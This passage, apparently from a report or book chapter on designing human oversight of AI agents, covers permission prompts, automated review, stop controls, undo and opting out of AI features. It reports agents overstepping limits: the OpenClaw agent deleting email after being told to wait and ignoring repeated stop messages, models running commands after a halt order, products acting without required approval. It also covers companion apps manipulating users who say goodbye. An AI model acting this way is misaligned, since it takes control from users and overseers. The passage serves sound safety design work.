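The study is limited because participants had no money or private data at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts. Assignment to the three groups was also only partly random, because Yan later added participants to the standing-rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among the 94 people from the random phase, the difference between standing rules and prompts for every action was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

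The comparison with automated review provides weaker evidence. Standing rules blocked 14.5 points less overreach, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which make chance findings more likely. The model in this experiment also passed every case of overreach to the user, so the result provides little evidence about products in which the reviewer blocks actions itself.

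The experiment is a good reason to doubt broad rules and rules that only require the agent to ask, but narrower rules may work better. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a permission system that offers narrower rules. When an agent needs permission to email a report, an ordinary prompt may offer "Allow" or "Always allow", and "Always allow" covers every later email, whatever its attachments or recipients. ConLeash lets the user choose which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. In a study, 16 participants gave these limited lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones in the ordinary interface.

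The woman could safely set the rule "always allow messages to my sister about travel dates" in advance. Her assistant could suggest it after she has approved several such messages, but she should have to confirm it. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

### What products offer and what users want

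Current products offer few rules as narrow as that. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, the chat and agent modes of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. They found users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review they could barely see or control.

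ChatGPT's chat and agent modes were at opposite extremes in how they handled permission. Chat mode asked users to approve every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any of them in advance. Agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

In the Claude chatbot, users could set each kind of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With email drafts set to "Needs approval", the chatbot sometimes created one without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A designer could reasonably let an agent write email drafts freely, since they do little harm, but this setting meant that the chatbot would ask first. A user who relied on it would have lost her chance to refuse, and she could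 prevent this only by blocking email drafts entirely.

Permission can be hard to withdraw, too. Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, the session kept that access even if she came back to it later, and the researchers found no way to revoke it inside the app. Only six of the 21 academic proposals clearly let people change or withdraw a permission afterwards. Commercial agents change quickly, so these findings may no longer describe current products, but designers can use them as a list of things to check.

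In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 57.9% wanted lasting information or logs showing what the agent had done, and 56.1% wanted finer controls over what it could do or reach. Only 22.4% said they refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. The respondents were volunteers who all work with software, so people who use an assistant for travel and email may want something simpler.

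### What automated review cannot know

Automated review works best against dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as an agent deleting a company's database or publishing its passwords. A personal assistant can also do things that are harmless in general but unwelcome to one person. Suppose the woman's assistant tells the client that Friday suits her. The message is polite and her calendar is free, so a reviewing model has no reason to block it. But she had hoped to keep the meeting on Thursday so she could spend Friday with her sister, and she hadn't told the assistant.

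Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't solve this problem, because the missing information is in the user's head and not in her request. Yan's experiment gives a small illustration. The model left all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who disagreed about them. Half of the 44 people in the automated-review group allowed the assistant to buy travel insurance, so if the model had decided on its own, it would have been wrong for 22 people either way.

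Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicted users' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and an assistant that has read someone's messages for a year may do better. It might even find the plan to see the sister, but it can't find a wish she never recorded or one she forms only when she sees the choice. If it learns from her past approvals, it will also learn from those she gave without reading the request.

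Defenders of automated review can reasonably reply that a tired user doesn't express her preference either. If she taps "allow" without looking, the assistant learns nothing from her answer about whether she wants to meet on Friday. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 20.6% of respondents said they approved requests by default. Yan also asked participants about similar actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" but later set an "ask" rule and received a prompt for the matching action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but approving prompts by habit would produce the same result.

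The reply is a good argument against asking about everything, but it doesn't supply the information the reviewing model lacks. Wang and colleagues compare the problem to browser warnings about unsafe websites, which most people once ignored. More people heeded the warnings after researchers simplified the wording, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic.

An assistant can divide the work in a similar way. Automated review can handle routine steps and block dangerous ones, which leaves the user enough attention for a short list of actions that always need her permission, such as spending her money. The reviewing model may block an action on that list, but it shouldn't approve one for her. If automated review is on by default, the list should be too, so that users who never open the settings still have it.

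### Writing a prompt that people can refuse

When an interface shows fewer prompts, each one has to give the user the information she needs to decide. Many prompts show her a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts in 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

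A prompt can also describe the next step accurately and still hide the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can see what is wrong only if she knows how the agent made the file.

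The researchers tested four layouts with 80 volunteers, 20 for each layout. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions. The third and fourth layouts contained the same facts, but the fourth put the user's instruction at the top and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps just above the buttons.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
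|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two layouts was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, the two layouts did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each. People may also be less alert in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the requests are harmful.

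The fullest prompt took about twice as long to answer as the shortest, so it isn't worth using everywhere. In the earlier flight example, the woman lost an hour to an unwanted change. At the catch rates in this test, the fullest prompt would save her time only if more than about 15 in 1,000 flight changes were unwanted. If she also lost five minutes each time she mistakenly refused a change she wanted, the threshold would be about 31 in 1,000. For calendar entries that she can fix in a minute, the fullest prompt would save time only if more than about nine in ten were unwanted.

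Hossain and colleagues draw four rules from their design: repeat the user's instruction, show the exact action, state its consequence, and let the user check each claim. The last rule protects them from a summary that is clear but wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

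The prompt should also make clear what "no" means. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a programming agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The researchers recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. When the woman turns down a flight, she may want a different Friday flight or not want to move the trip at all.

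Here is a poor prompt for the Denver case:

> **Update Denver trip?**
>
> The assistant wants to use: modify_booking
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Cancel]

It leaves out the price and the fact that the client hasn't confirmed the new date. "Always allow" could cover every future booking, and "Cancel" could mean closing the message or cancelling the trip. A better version would be:

> **Cancel Thursday's flight to Denver and buy a Friday one for $212 more?**
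>
> You asked: "If the meeting moves, move my flight."
>
> **The meeting hasn't moved yet.** Your client wrote that it "may" move to Friday. [Read his email]
>
> **Cancel:** Thursday, 8:10 a.m. To get a seat back, you would have to pay the fare on offer at the time.
>
> **Buy:** Friday, 12:05 p.m., one traveller, non-refundable. You pay $212 now, after credit for the Thursday ticket.
>
> [Keep Thursday] [Show other Friday flights] [Change to Friday]

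The heading gives the action and the price because many people read little else. A third of the practitioners surveyed said they skim requests, and a quarter said they focus on the command or title. The three buttons are the same size, and each is labeled with its result. "Show other Friday flights" rejects only this ticket, while "Keep Thursday" rejects the whole change, so the booking tool should then block any other attempt to move the trip until she asks for a change.

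## Stopping, pausing and undoing an agent's actions

A permission prompt protects the user only if the agent shows it. When an agent acts without asking, the user has to stop it and repair what it has done. This can be hard, as Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, found in February 2026 when her OpenClaw agent began clearing out her email.

### What went wrong in Summer Yue's inbox

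Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The conversation and everything the agent has read must fit in the language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window fills up, OpenClaw condenses the older text, a step called compaction. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her. The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but she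 had just repeated the rule in her question, so its answer is poor evidence that the rule had survived compaction.

Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes.

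Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but in the exchange quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Archived mail stays in the account and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so the executive may have been able to recover much of it.

The first of three failures was that the rule existed only as text in the conversation. The test inbox couldn't reveal this weakness if it was too small to trigger compaction. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent afterwards saved the rule to a memory file, which survives compaction. But the model still has to follow the file, whereas a block in the mail tool itself would have worked even after the instruction was lost.

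Her requests to stop also went through the same chat as everything else. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw's code already recognised a plain "stop", Tom's Hardware reports, but her longer messages apparently went to the model as ordinary conversation. Version 2026.2.24, released within days, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026). All three of her messages are now on the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. However, the phrase still has to be the whole message, and "stop deleting my email" isn't on the list. People shouldn't have to guess which wording will stop an agent.

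Finally, Yue could start the agent's work from her phone but couldn't reliably stop it from there, and the control that worked was on another machine.

### What a stop control needs

The case suggests four requirements for a stop control. Software outside the model has to enforce it, the user has to be able to reach it from every device she uses, it has to take effect immediately, and it has to give her a clear account of what the agent did and didn't do.

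The evidence for enforcement outside the model comes from *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), in which agents were told to halt partway through a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 trials. They never mentioned the halt message when it appeared in a command's output. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the message was in the command output.

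In a further test with six models, agents stopped on their own in 23% of 120 runs. A program that watched for the halt message and ended the run itself succeeded in all 120, but this was guaranteed by design because the model had no chance to continue. Several of the models are old, and newer ones may comply more often. But a model also has good reason to ignore orders in a web page or a command's output, because an attacker may have put them there. A stop button with its own channel avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to judge whether the order is genuine.

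*Panic Stop*, from the small project GoClaw, describes a useful way to make an agent easy to stop. The program checks whether each incoming message is "STOP" before it does any other processing. If so, it cancels all of that user's sessions, interrupts any tools in use and confirms that it has done so. A button on the phone's lock screen would be even easier to reach. The user also needs a fallback for when the assistant's server doesn't respond, such as a page at her email provider where she can withdraw the assistant's access.

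A stop control may not take effect at once, because ending the model's run doesn't necessarily end a command the model has already started. Yue's agent had written a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old, and a script with such a loop can keep deleting after the model has stopped. OpenClaw's documentation still tells users to ask the agent to end its background processes, which leaves the model to carry out the request. A stop control should end those processes directly, along with any queued actions and any other agents working on the task.

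An immediate stop can leave a task half finished. If the woman with the Denver trip presses stop after the assistant has cancelled her Thursday seat but before it has bought the Friday one, she has no flight. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt messages lets the agent complete the minimal step needed to reach a safe state. That is sensible for a cooperative request, but in a stop control it would leave the model to decide which step is minimal. It is better to stop at once and show her the gap:

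> **Stopped at 3:42 p.m. The assistant can't do anything more until you restart it.**
>
> **Done:** Cancelled your Thursday flight. You have no flight to Denver at the moment.
>
> **Not done:** Friday flight. Message to your client.
>
> **Not confirmed:** The hotel received a request to change your dates but hasn't replied.
>
> [See available flights] [Contact the hotel]

The program should build this message from the airline's and hotel's replies, not from the model's summary of its work. A designer can also arrange the task so that stopping it does less harm. For example, if the airline allows it, the agent can exchange the ticket in one transaction, so that she always has a seat during the change.

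### Pausing, taking over and changing the request

Often the user doesn't want to end the task. *Magentic-UI*, for example, lets people take over the browser while the agent is working, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats pausing and modifying a task as separate operations that can follow one another. An interface needs to distinguish four requests:

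| Request | What the system should do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the task and cancel everything waiting | The task is left half finished |
| Pause | Take no further action but keep its place | Fares or messages change before it resumes |
| Take over | Let the user carry out steps herself | The agent resumes without noticing what she changed |
| Change the request | Continue towards the new goal | The agent carries on with parts of the old one |

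The stop button should be the largest and should never prompt the user for a reason. The other three can share a less prominent place, because a user who chooses the wrong one can still press stop.

A changed request usually has to go through the model, which must work out how the change affects the rest of the task. OpenClaw normally passes a new message to the model at the next break in its work. Under other settings, it holds the message until the current run ends, or aborts the run and starts again with the new message. If the woman types "aisle seat, please" while the assistant is booking, the assistant will receive the request before it pays under only some of these settings. The interface should therefore show whether the agent has received a message or is holding it for later.

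An agent may receive the message and still not apply it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which tests how well agents adapt to a change partway through a task. It uses 165 tasks on copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. For each task, the researchers had a model rewrite the request to be incomplete or wrong and write a later message correcting it, then checked these messages by hand. To test an agent, the researchers ran it on the faulty request to count its steps, replayed those steps, inserted the correction 60% of the way through and let the agent continue.

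The messages were of three kinds. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a mistake and a retraction removes a condition. This table gives the share of tasks completed correctly by the strongest and weakest of the six models, calculated from the paper's counts:

| | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with the message | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without it | 13% | 2% | 30% |
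| Mistral Large 3, with the message | 22% | 18% | 19% |
| Mistral Large 3, without it | 8% | 2% | 13% |

The messages clearly helped, but even the best model failed almost half the time. Some of those failures may have little to do with interruption. In the comparison runs, the agents received only the faulty request, so the results don't show how often they would have succeeded with the correct request from the start.

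In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave it a new starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. The woman's assistant could make the same mistake by replying "Friday, got it" while the booking form still shows Thursday. After she asks for a change, the interface should show her the updated form or booking, because the assistant's reply doesn't prove that it made the change.

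InterruptBench tests how agents handle changed requests, not stop commands, so its percentages don't show whether a stop button works. They are also a poor guide to current agents, because newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

Even a perfect stop control works only after someone has noticed the problem and reached it. The damage in the meantime is:

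Actions taken = speed × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time for it to act)

Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second. The user needs 30 seconds to notice and 60 to get to the computer, and the control takes 5 seconds to act. The agent runs for 95 seconds and deletes 190 emails. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare safeguards:

| Safeguard | Emails removed | Emails lost for good |
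|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 190 |
| A stop button on her phone, reached in 5 seconds | 80 | 80 |
| A speed limit of one deletion every 5 seconds | 19 | 19 |
| A 10-minute holding period before each deletion | 0, with 190 waiting | 0 |
| A recoverable bin | 190 | 0, if she restores them in time |

The speed limit also slows work the user wants. Deleting 2,000 old newsletters would take nearly three hours instead of 17 minutes. The limit must also count emails rather than commands, since a single command can trash thousands of emails. A limit on commands wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database.

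A holding period saves every email in this example only if the stop button also cancels the waiting deletions. Otherwise the agent stops, but the 190 emails still disappear ten minutes later. She also has to be there to press the button. If the agent starts while she is asleep and she finds out eight hours later, it could have requested 57,600 deletions, and the holding period would save only the last 1,200.

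She can still recover the emails from the bin in that case, provided the agent has no permission to empty it. Restoring them takes time, though, particularly if she has to pick them out from emails she deleted herself. At five seconds each, 190 emails would take about 16 minutes, so the interface should let her restore everything the agent removed in one step.

A cap on total deletions also works while she sleeps. If the mail tool pauses after 50 deletions until she has looked at them, the agent can remove at most 50 emails, however long she takes to notice. This adds one extra interruption during a large clear-out, and the tool can alert her phone when it pauses. For a personal inbox, a cap and a protected bin are probably the best first choices, since neither depends on her watching.

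### Why people miss errors they could have stopped

The 30 seconds allowed for noticing may be too short, because many of an agent's mistakes look like normal progress and are harder to see than deleted emails. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, which showed them the agent's plan, each action and a live view of its browser. They could step in at any time. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task asked what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

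Some participants saw a warning sign but didn't act on it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

The second study asked people to judge finished tasks using three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, they recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows the agent's plan more clearly than details such as a price, which the agent can misread even when its plan is sensible.

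The third study tested the fuller display of requirements described under "Writing a prompt that people can refuse". People who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds on average with this display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. But people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it when they used the fuller display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this higher confidence.

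Each study had only 12 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The second and third studies also used finished tasks, so they measure how well people check an agent's work, not how quickly they would stop it. They still give designers good reason not to rely on a scrolling list of steps. For the Denver trip, the screen should show the flight, date and price on the airline's own page. A program can watch for the unusual patterns that people overlook and send an alert such as "50 emails deleted in the last minute".

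### Undoing what the agent has done

An undo feature often can't fully reverse an action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A change to a private calendar entry can meet all three. A cancelled flight fails the second, because only the airline can give the seat back. An email fails the third once the client has read it, even if the sender has a full copy.

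Waghmare and Sufi classify agents' actions by how well they can be undone. Some can be fully reversed, some can be made good at a known and limited cost, some need another person or an unpredictable amount of work to repair, and some have no remedy. They used these classes to label 536 tools that agents can call, marking 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. The labels are drafts, and when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched.

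Their experiments show why a designer should test an undo button instead of assuming it works. They closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting did not come back in any of the three.

Undo can also destroy newer work. In another experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else changed a different paragraph, and the program then restored the original file. This erased the person's change every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Likewise, if the assistant restores Tuesday's version of the woman's calendar on Wednesday, it may delete a dentist's appointment she added that morning.

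Undoing an action doesn't correct what the agent believes, as in the earlier example of the stored preference for Friday flights. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats an agent's beliefs separately from the changes it has made in the world.

A system can undo an agent's action only if it has recorded how to reverse it. It has to make that record when the agent acts, because the necessary details may be gone by the time someone asks to undo the action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing effects outside the system is even rarer.

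The same record can serve as a log for the user if it is readable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that the way an agent acts affects how easily people can inspect or reverse what it did. An agent that clicks on a screen may record only where it clicked, while one that sends a command to the calendar service can record the command's name and the old and new values. Such commands are often easier to log but can do more damage at once. A useful entry would be "3:41 p.m. Moved Denver meeting from Thursday to Friday", with an undo button beside it and a note of anything that undoing won't reverse, such as an invitation already sent.

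Discarding a change that hasn't taken effect is even easier. The assistant can write the client's email as a draft, edit a copy of a document, and show calendar changes as proposals that the woman applies together. This is called staging, and it lets her review the changes when she has time, instead of having to intervene while the assistant is acting. But proposals can pile up until she applies them all unread, and some go out of date. For example, a staged flight booking doesn't hold the fare.

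The assistant should ask before taking any action that can't be undone. If an unwanted message has already gone out, the assistant can draft a correction, but the woman should decide whether to send it, since a second message may draw attention to something the client would otherwise have ignored.

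## Declining AI altogether and leaving without penalty

A stop button ends one task, but a person may want to give up the assistant for good or never start using it. The woman with the Denver trip might prefer to answer her own mail and book her own flights. She then needs a switch that turns the AI off, keeps it off and still lets her do both. Leaving can also be difficult when the product is designed to dissuade her, or when someone else, such as her hospital, is using the AI.

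### Designing an off switch

Two disputes in July 2026 concerned AI features that people hadn't asked for. After a backlash from users, Microsoft agreed to let people turn off three AI features in Teams, its workplace chat and meeting program, according to Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt*. Meta paused a controversial image-generation tool for Instagram, which Iowa Public Radio's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026) linked to a wider debate about whether AI features should stay off until a user turns them on. Pausing a tool removes it for everyone, including people who liked it, while an off switch lets each person decide.

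People who never open the settings get whatever the default is. If a feature is on by default, a person who doesn't know it is running can't refuse it. Companies reasonably argue for leaving features on because people can't discover a useful tool they never see. A designer can often satisfy both concerns by showing a button and running nothing until the user presses it. This doesn't work for features that run in the background, such as one that reads all of a user's mail to suggest tasks, so those should be off until the user agrees. Few Firefox users turned AI off when they had the choice (see "What records of use show about a failing interface"), but a designer can't infer from that how many would have turned it on.

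A single switch for all AI features is easy to find, but it forces a person to give up the features she likes along with the ones she doesn't. Separate switches avoid this penalty, but she has to find them all to turn AI off completely. An interface can offer both if each feature runs only when the main switch and its own switch are on. Turning off the main switch then stops every feature, and turning it back on restores her earlier choices.

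The label on the switch also has to match what it controls. In October 2026, Microsoft was testing a switch in Edge Canary, an early version of its browser, for on-device AI, which runs on the user's own computer instead of a company's servers. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI*, pointed out that it was unclear exactly what the switch turned off. Someone who wants no AI in her browser might use the switch and still have features that run on a server. Someone worried about privacy might turn off the features that keep her data on her computer and leave on the ones that send it elsewhere.

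"AI" is a vague label. Spam filters and fraud checks often use machine learning, and many people who dislike AI writing tools would still want both. The interface should therefore list what stops and what keeps running when someone turns AI off. It should also have a separate control for training, which means using people's data to improve a model. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from a US digital rights group, notes that by default many AI tools collect data on how people use them. It argues that people should always be able to opt out of training, whether or not they like the features. Opting out of training doesn't stop a tool from reading someone's mail to do its work, so the two controls need different names.

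Some features involve several people. If one person in a meeting turns off automatic notes but the organiser leaves them on, the software may still record what she says. The designers can then promise her only that the AI won't take notes for her. To keep her words out of other people's notes, the program would have to omit them or ask the whole group for permission before it starts.

An update can undo a refusal without changing the setting. Suppose a user turns off "smart replies" and the company later replaces it with "writing help", which is on by default. Her old choice is still in the database, but it no longer controls anything. A new feature should start off for anyone whose main AI switch is off, and if the company splits one setting into three, all three should keep the user's old choice. A tester can check this by turning everything off, installing the update and looking at the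 settings again on each device.

Finally, people who decline AI still have to be able to complete their task. Before adding an AI feature, a designer can list what people already do with the product and later check that they can still do it with the feature off. If the travel app once had a search form, it should keep the form. Maintaining a version without AI costs money, particularly when few people use it, so a company may reasonably make that version plainer, but it should not make it worse on purpose.

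A settings page for the woman's assistant could look like this:

> **AI is off**
>
> This applies to all your devices and to any AI features we add later.
>
> **Stopped:** Reading your mail, drafting replies, booking trips
>
> **Still running:** Spam filter, fraud checks on your card
>
> **You can still:** Write mail, search for flights, see past bookings
>
> **Saved about you:** 14 preferences, including "prefers Friday flights" [See and delete]
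>
> [Choose features one by one] [Turn AI on]

### Counting the steps needed to leave

The University of Michigan counted three changes to turn off Google's smart features and none to keep them. That count describes the default well, but it doesn't show whether turning the features off is as easy as turning them on. To compare the two, a tester should start with the feature off, count the steps to turn it on, and then count the steps to turn it off again.

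Suppose the woman's assistant advertises its drafting feature in a banner above her inbox, and one tap turns it on. Turning it off takes seven steps: she opens the menu, then Settings, Account, AI features and Drafting, moves the switch and confirms. Putting "Turn off drafting" in a small menu beside each draft would reduce this to two. Turning a feature on and off doesn't have to take the same number of steps, because a confirmation can prevent a serious accident, but turning off drafting is easy to reverse and doesn't need one.

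Counting taps can miss obstacles. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) lists several that earlier research found in other digital products. Some companies require people to confirm account deletion by email, or allow it only from a desktop browser. Others keep the person's data indefinitely. A refusal button may also carry an embarrassing label, such as "No, I like paying full price", which adds no steps but makes refusing less pleasant. A tester should therefore record waiting time, changes of device and the wording of each button as well as the number of taps.

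Deleting the app may not be enough to leave an AI agent that has access to other accounts. The agent's server could still have permission to read the user's mail, and the subscription could continue. A single "Leave" command should withdraw that access, stop future payments and cancel pending tasks. It should then offer users a copy of their data and the choice to delete it. If the company must keep some records, such as receipts, it should list them on the last screen and state how long it will keep them.

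### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation, friendship or romance with an AI character. People often say goodbye to the character before leaving, although they could just close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in about 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and a company that earns money from advertising or subscriptions has a reason to delay her.

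The researchers audited six popular apps to see how they respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o, a language model, play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers sorted the 1,200 replies by hand. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or pressed them with questions. Others tempted the user with a reward, implied that leaving would hurt the character, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

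De Freitas and colleagues classed 37.4% of replies from five of the apps as manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. Including it lowers the average to about 31%.

These figures describe replies to scripted farewells after short conversations, so they don't show how often a typical user gets such a reply. They also don't prove that the companies wrote the tactics deliberately. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive reply there may come from the personality someone gave the character. Flourish's result does suggest that an app can offer companionship without these replies.

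The researchers then tested whether the replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, then sent a goodbye from a short list. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

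| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
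| Hints at one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

The paper's headline finding is that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is closer to the rise in messages than to the rise in time spent, which was about sixfold. Even the most effective reply kept people for an average of only 98 seconds, in a single conversation with an unfamiliar AI companion. The experiments don't show how such replies affect someone who has used a companion every day for a year.

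Participants rated their enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained it when the companion hinted at one more thing, while anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once more. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. When the companion refused to let go, one participant offered to talk again after 8 p.m. Others were annoyed. On Reddit, people who had taken part called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

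A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment. Companies also have the least commercial reason to drop this tactic, because it kept people longest without making them more likely to say they would quit. De Freitas said in an interview with Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at recognising the hook as manipulation. But in his own research, people rated all five replies, including the hook, as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A more recent summary of the research, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive manipulative intent.

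Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* reports that De Freitas advised companies to reconsider these tactics, or at least to use only some of them. A company that chose which to keep based only on its own reputation might keep the curiosity hook, which delays users the most. A designer who wants people to be able to leave should drop all the tactics. The companion can answer with a short farewell that asks no question and makes no new offer, and the app should not send a message afterwards to draw the user back.

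An assistant sometimes has a good reason to mention something as a user leaves. If a fare she is considering expires at 6 p.m., the assistant should tell her everything at once: "The $212 fare expires at 6 p.m." She can then leave or act on it. An assistant that says "Before you go, there's something about your flight" is withholding the fact to make her stay. A goodbye can also signal danger if someone has been talking about suicide, and an AI companion should respond to that danger instead of treating the goodbye as an ordinary one.

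Software will sometimes misread a goodbye. The researchers counted farewells by searching for 60 common phrases, and an app that did the same could mistake "I said goodbye to my mother" for the end of a conversation. If the companion then stops asking questions, it does little harm because the user can carry on talking, but closing the chat would interrupt her.

### Can a patient refuse AI diagnosis?

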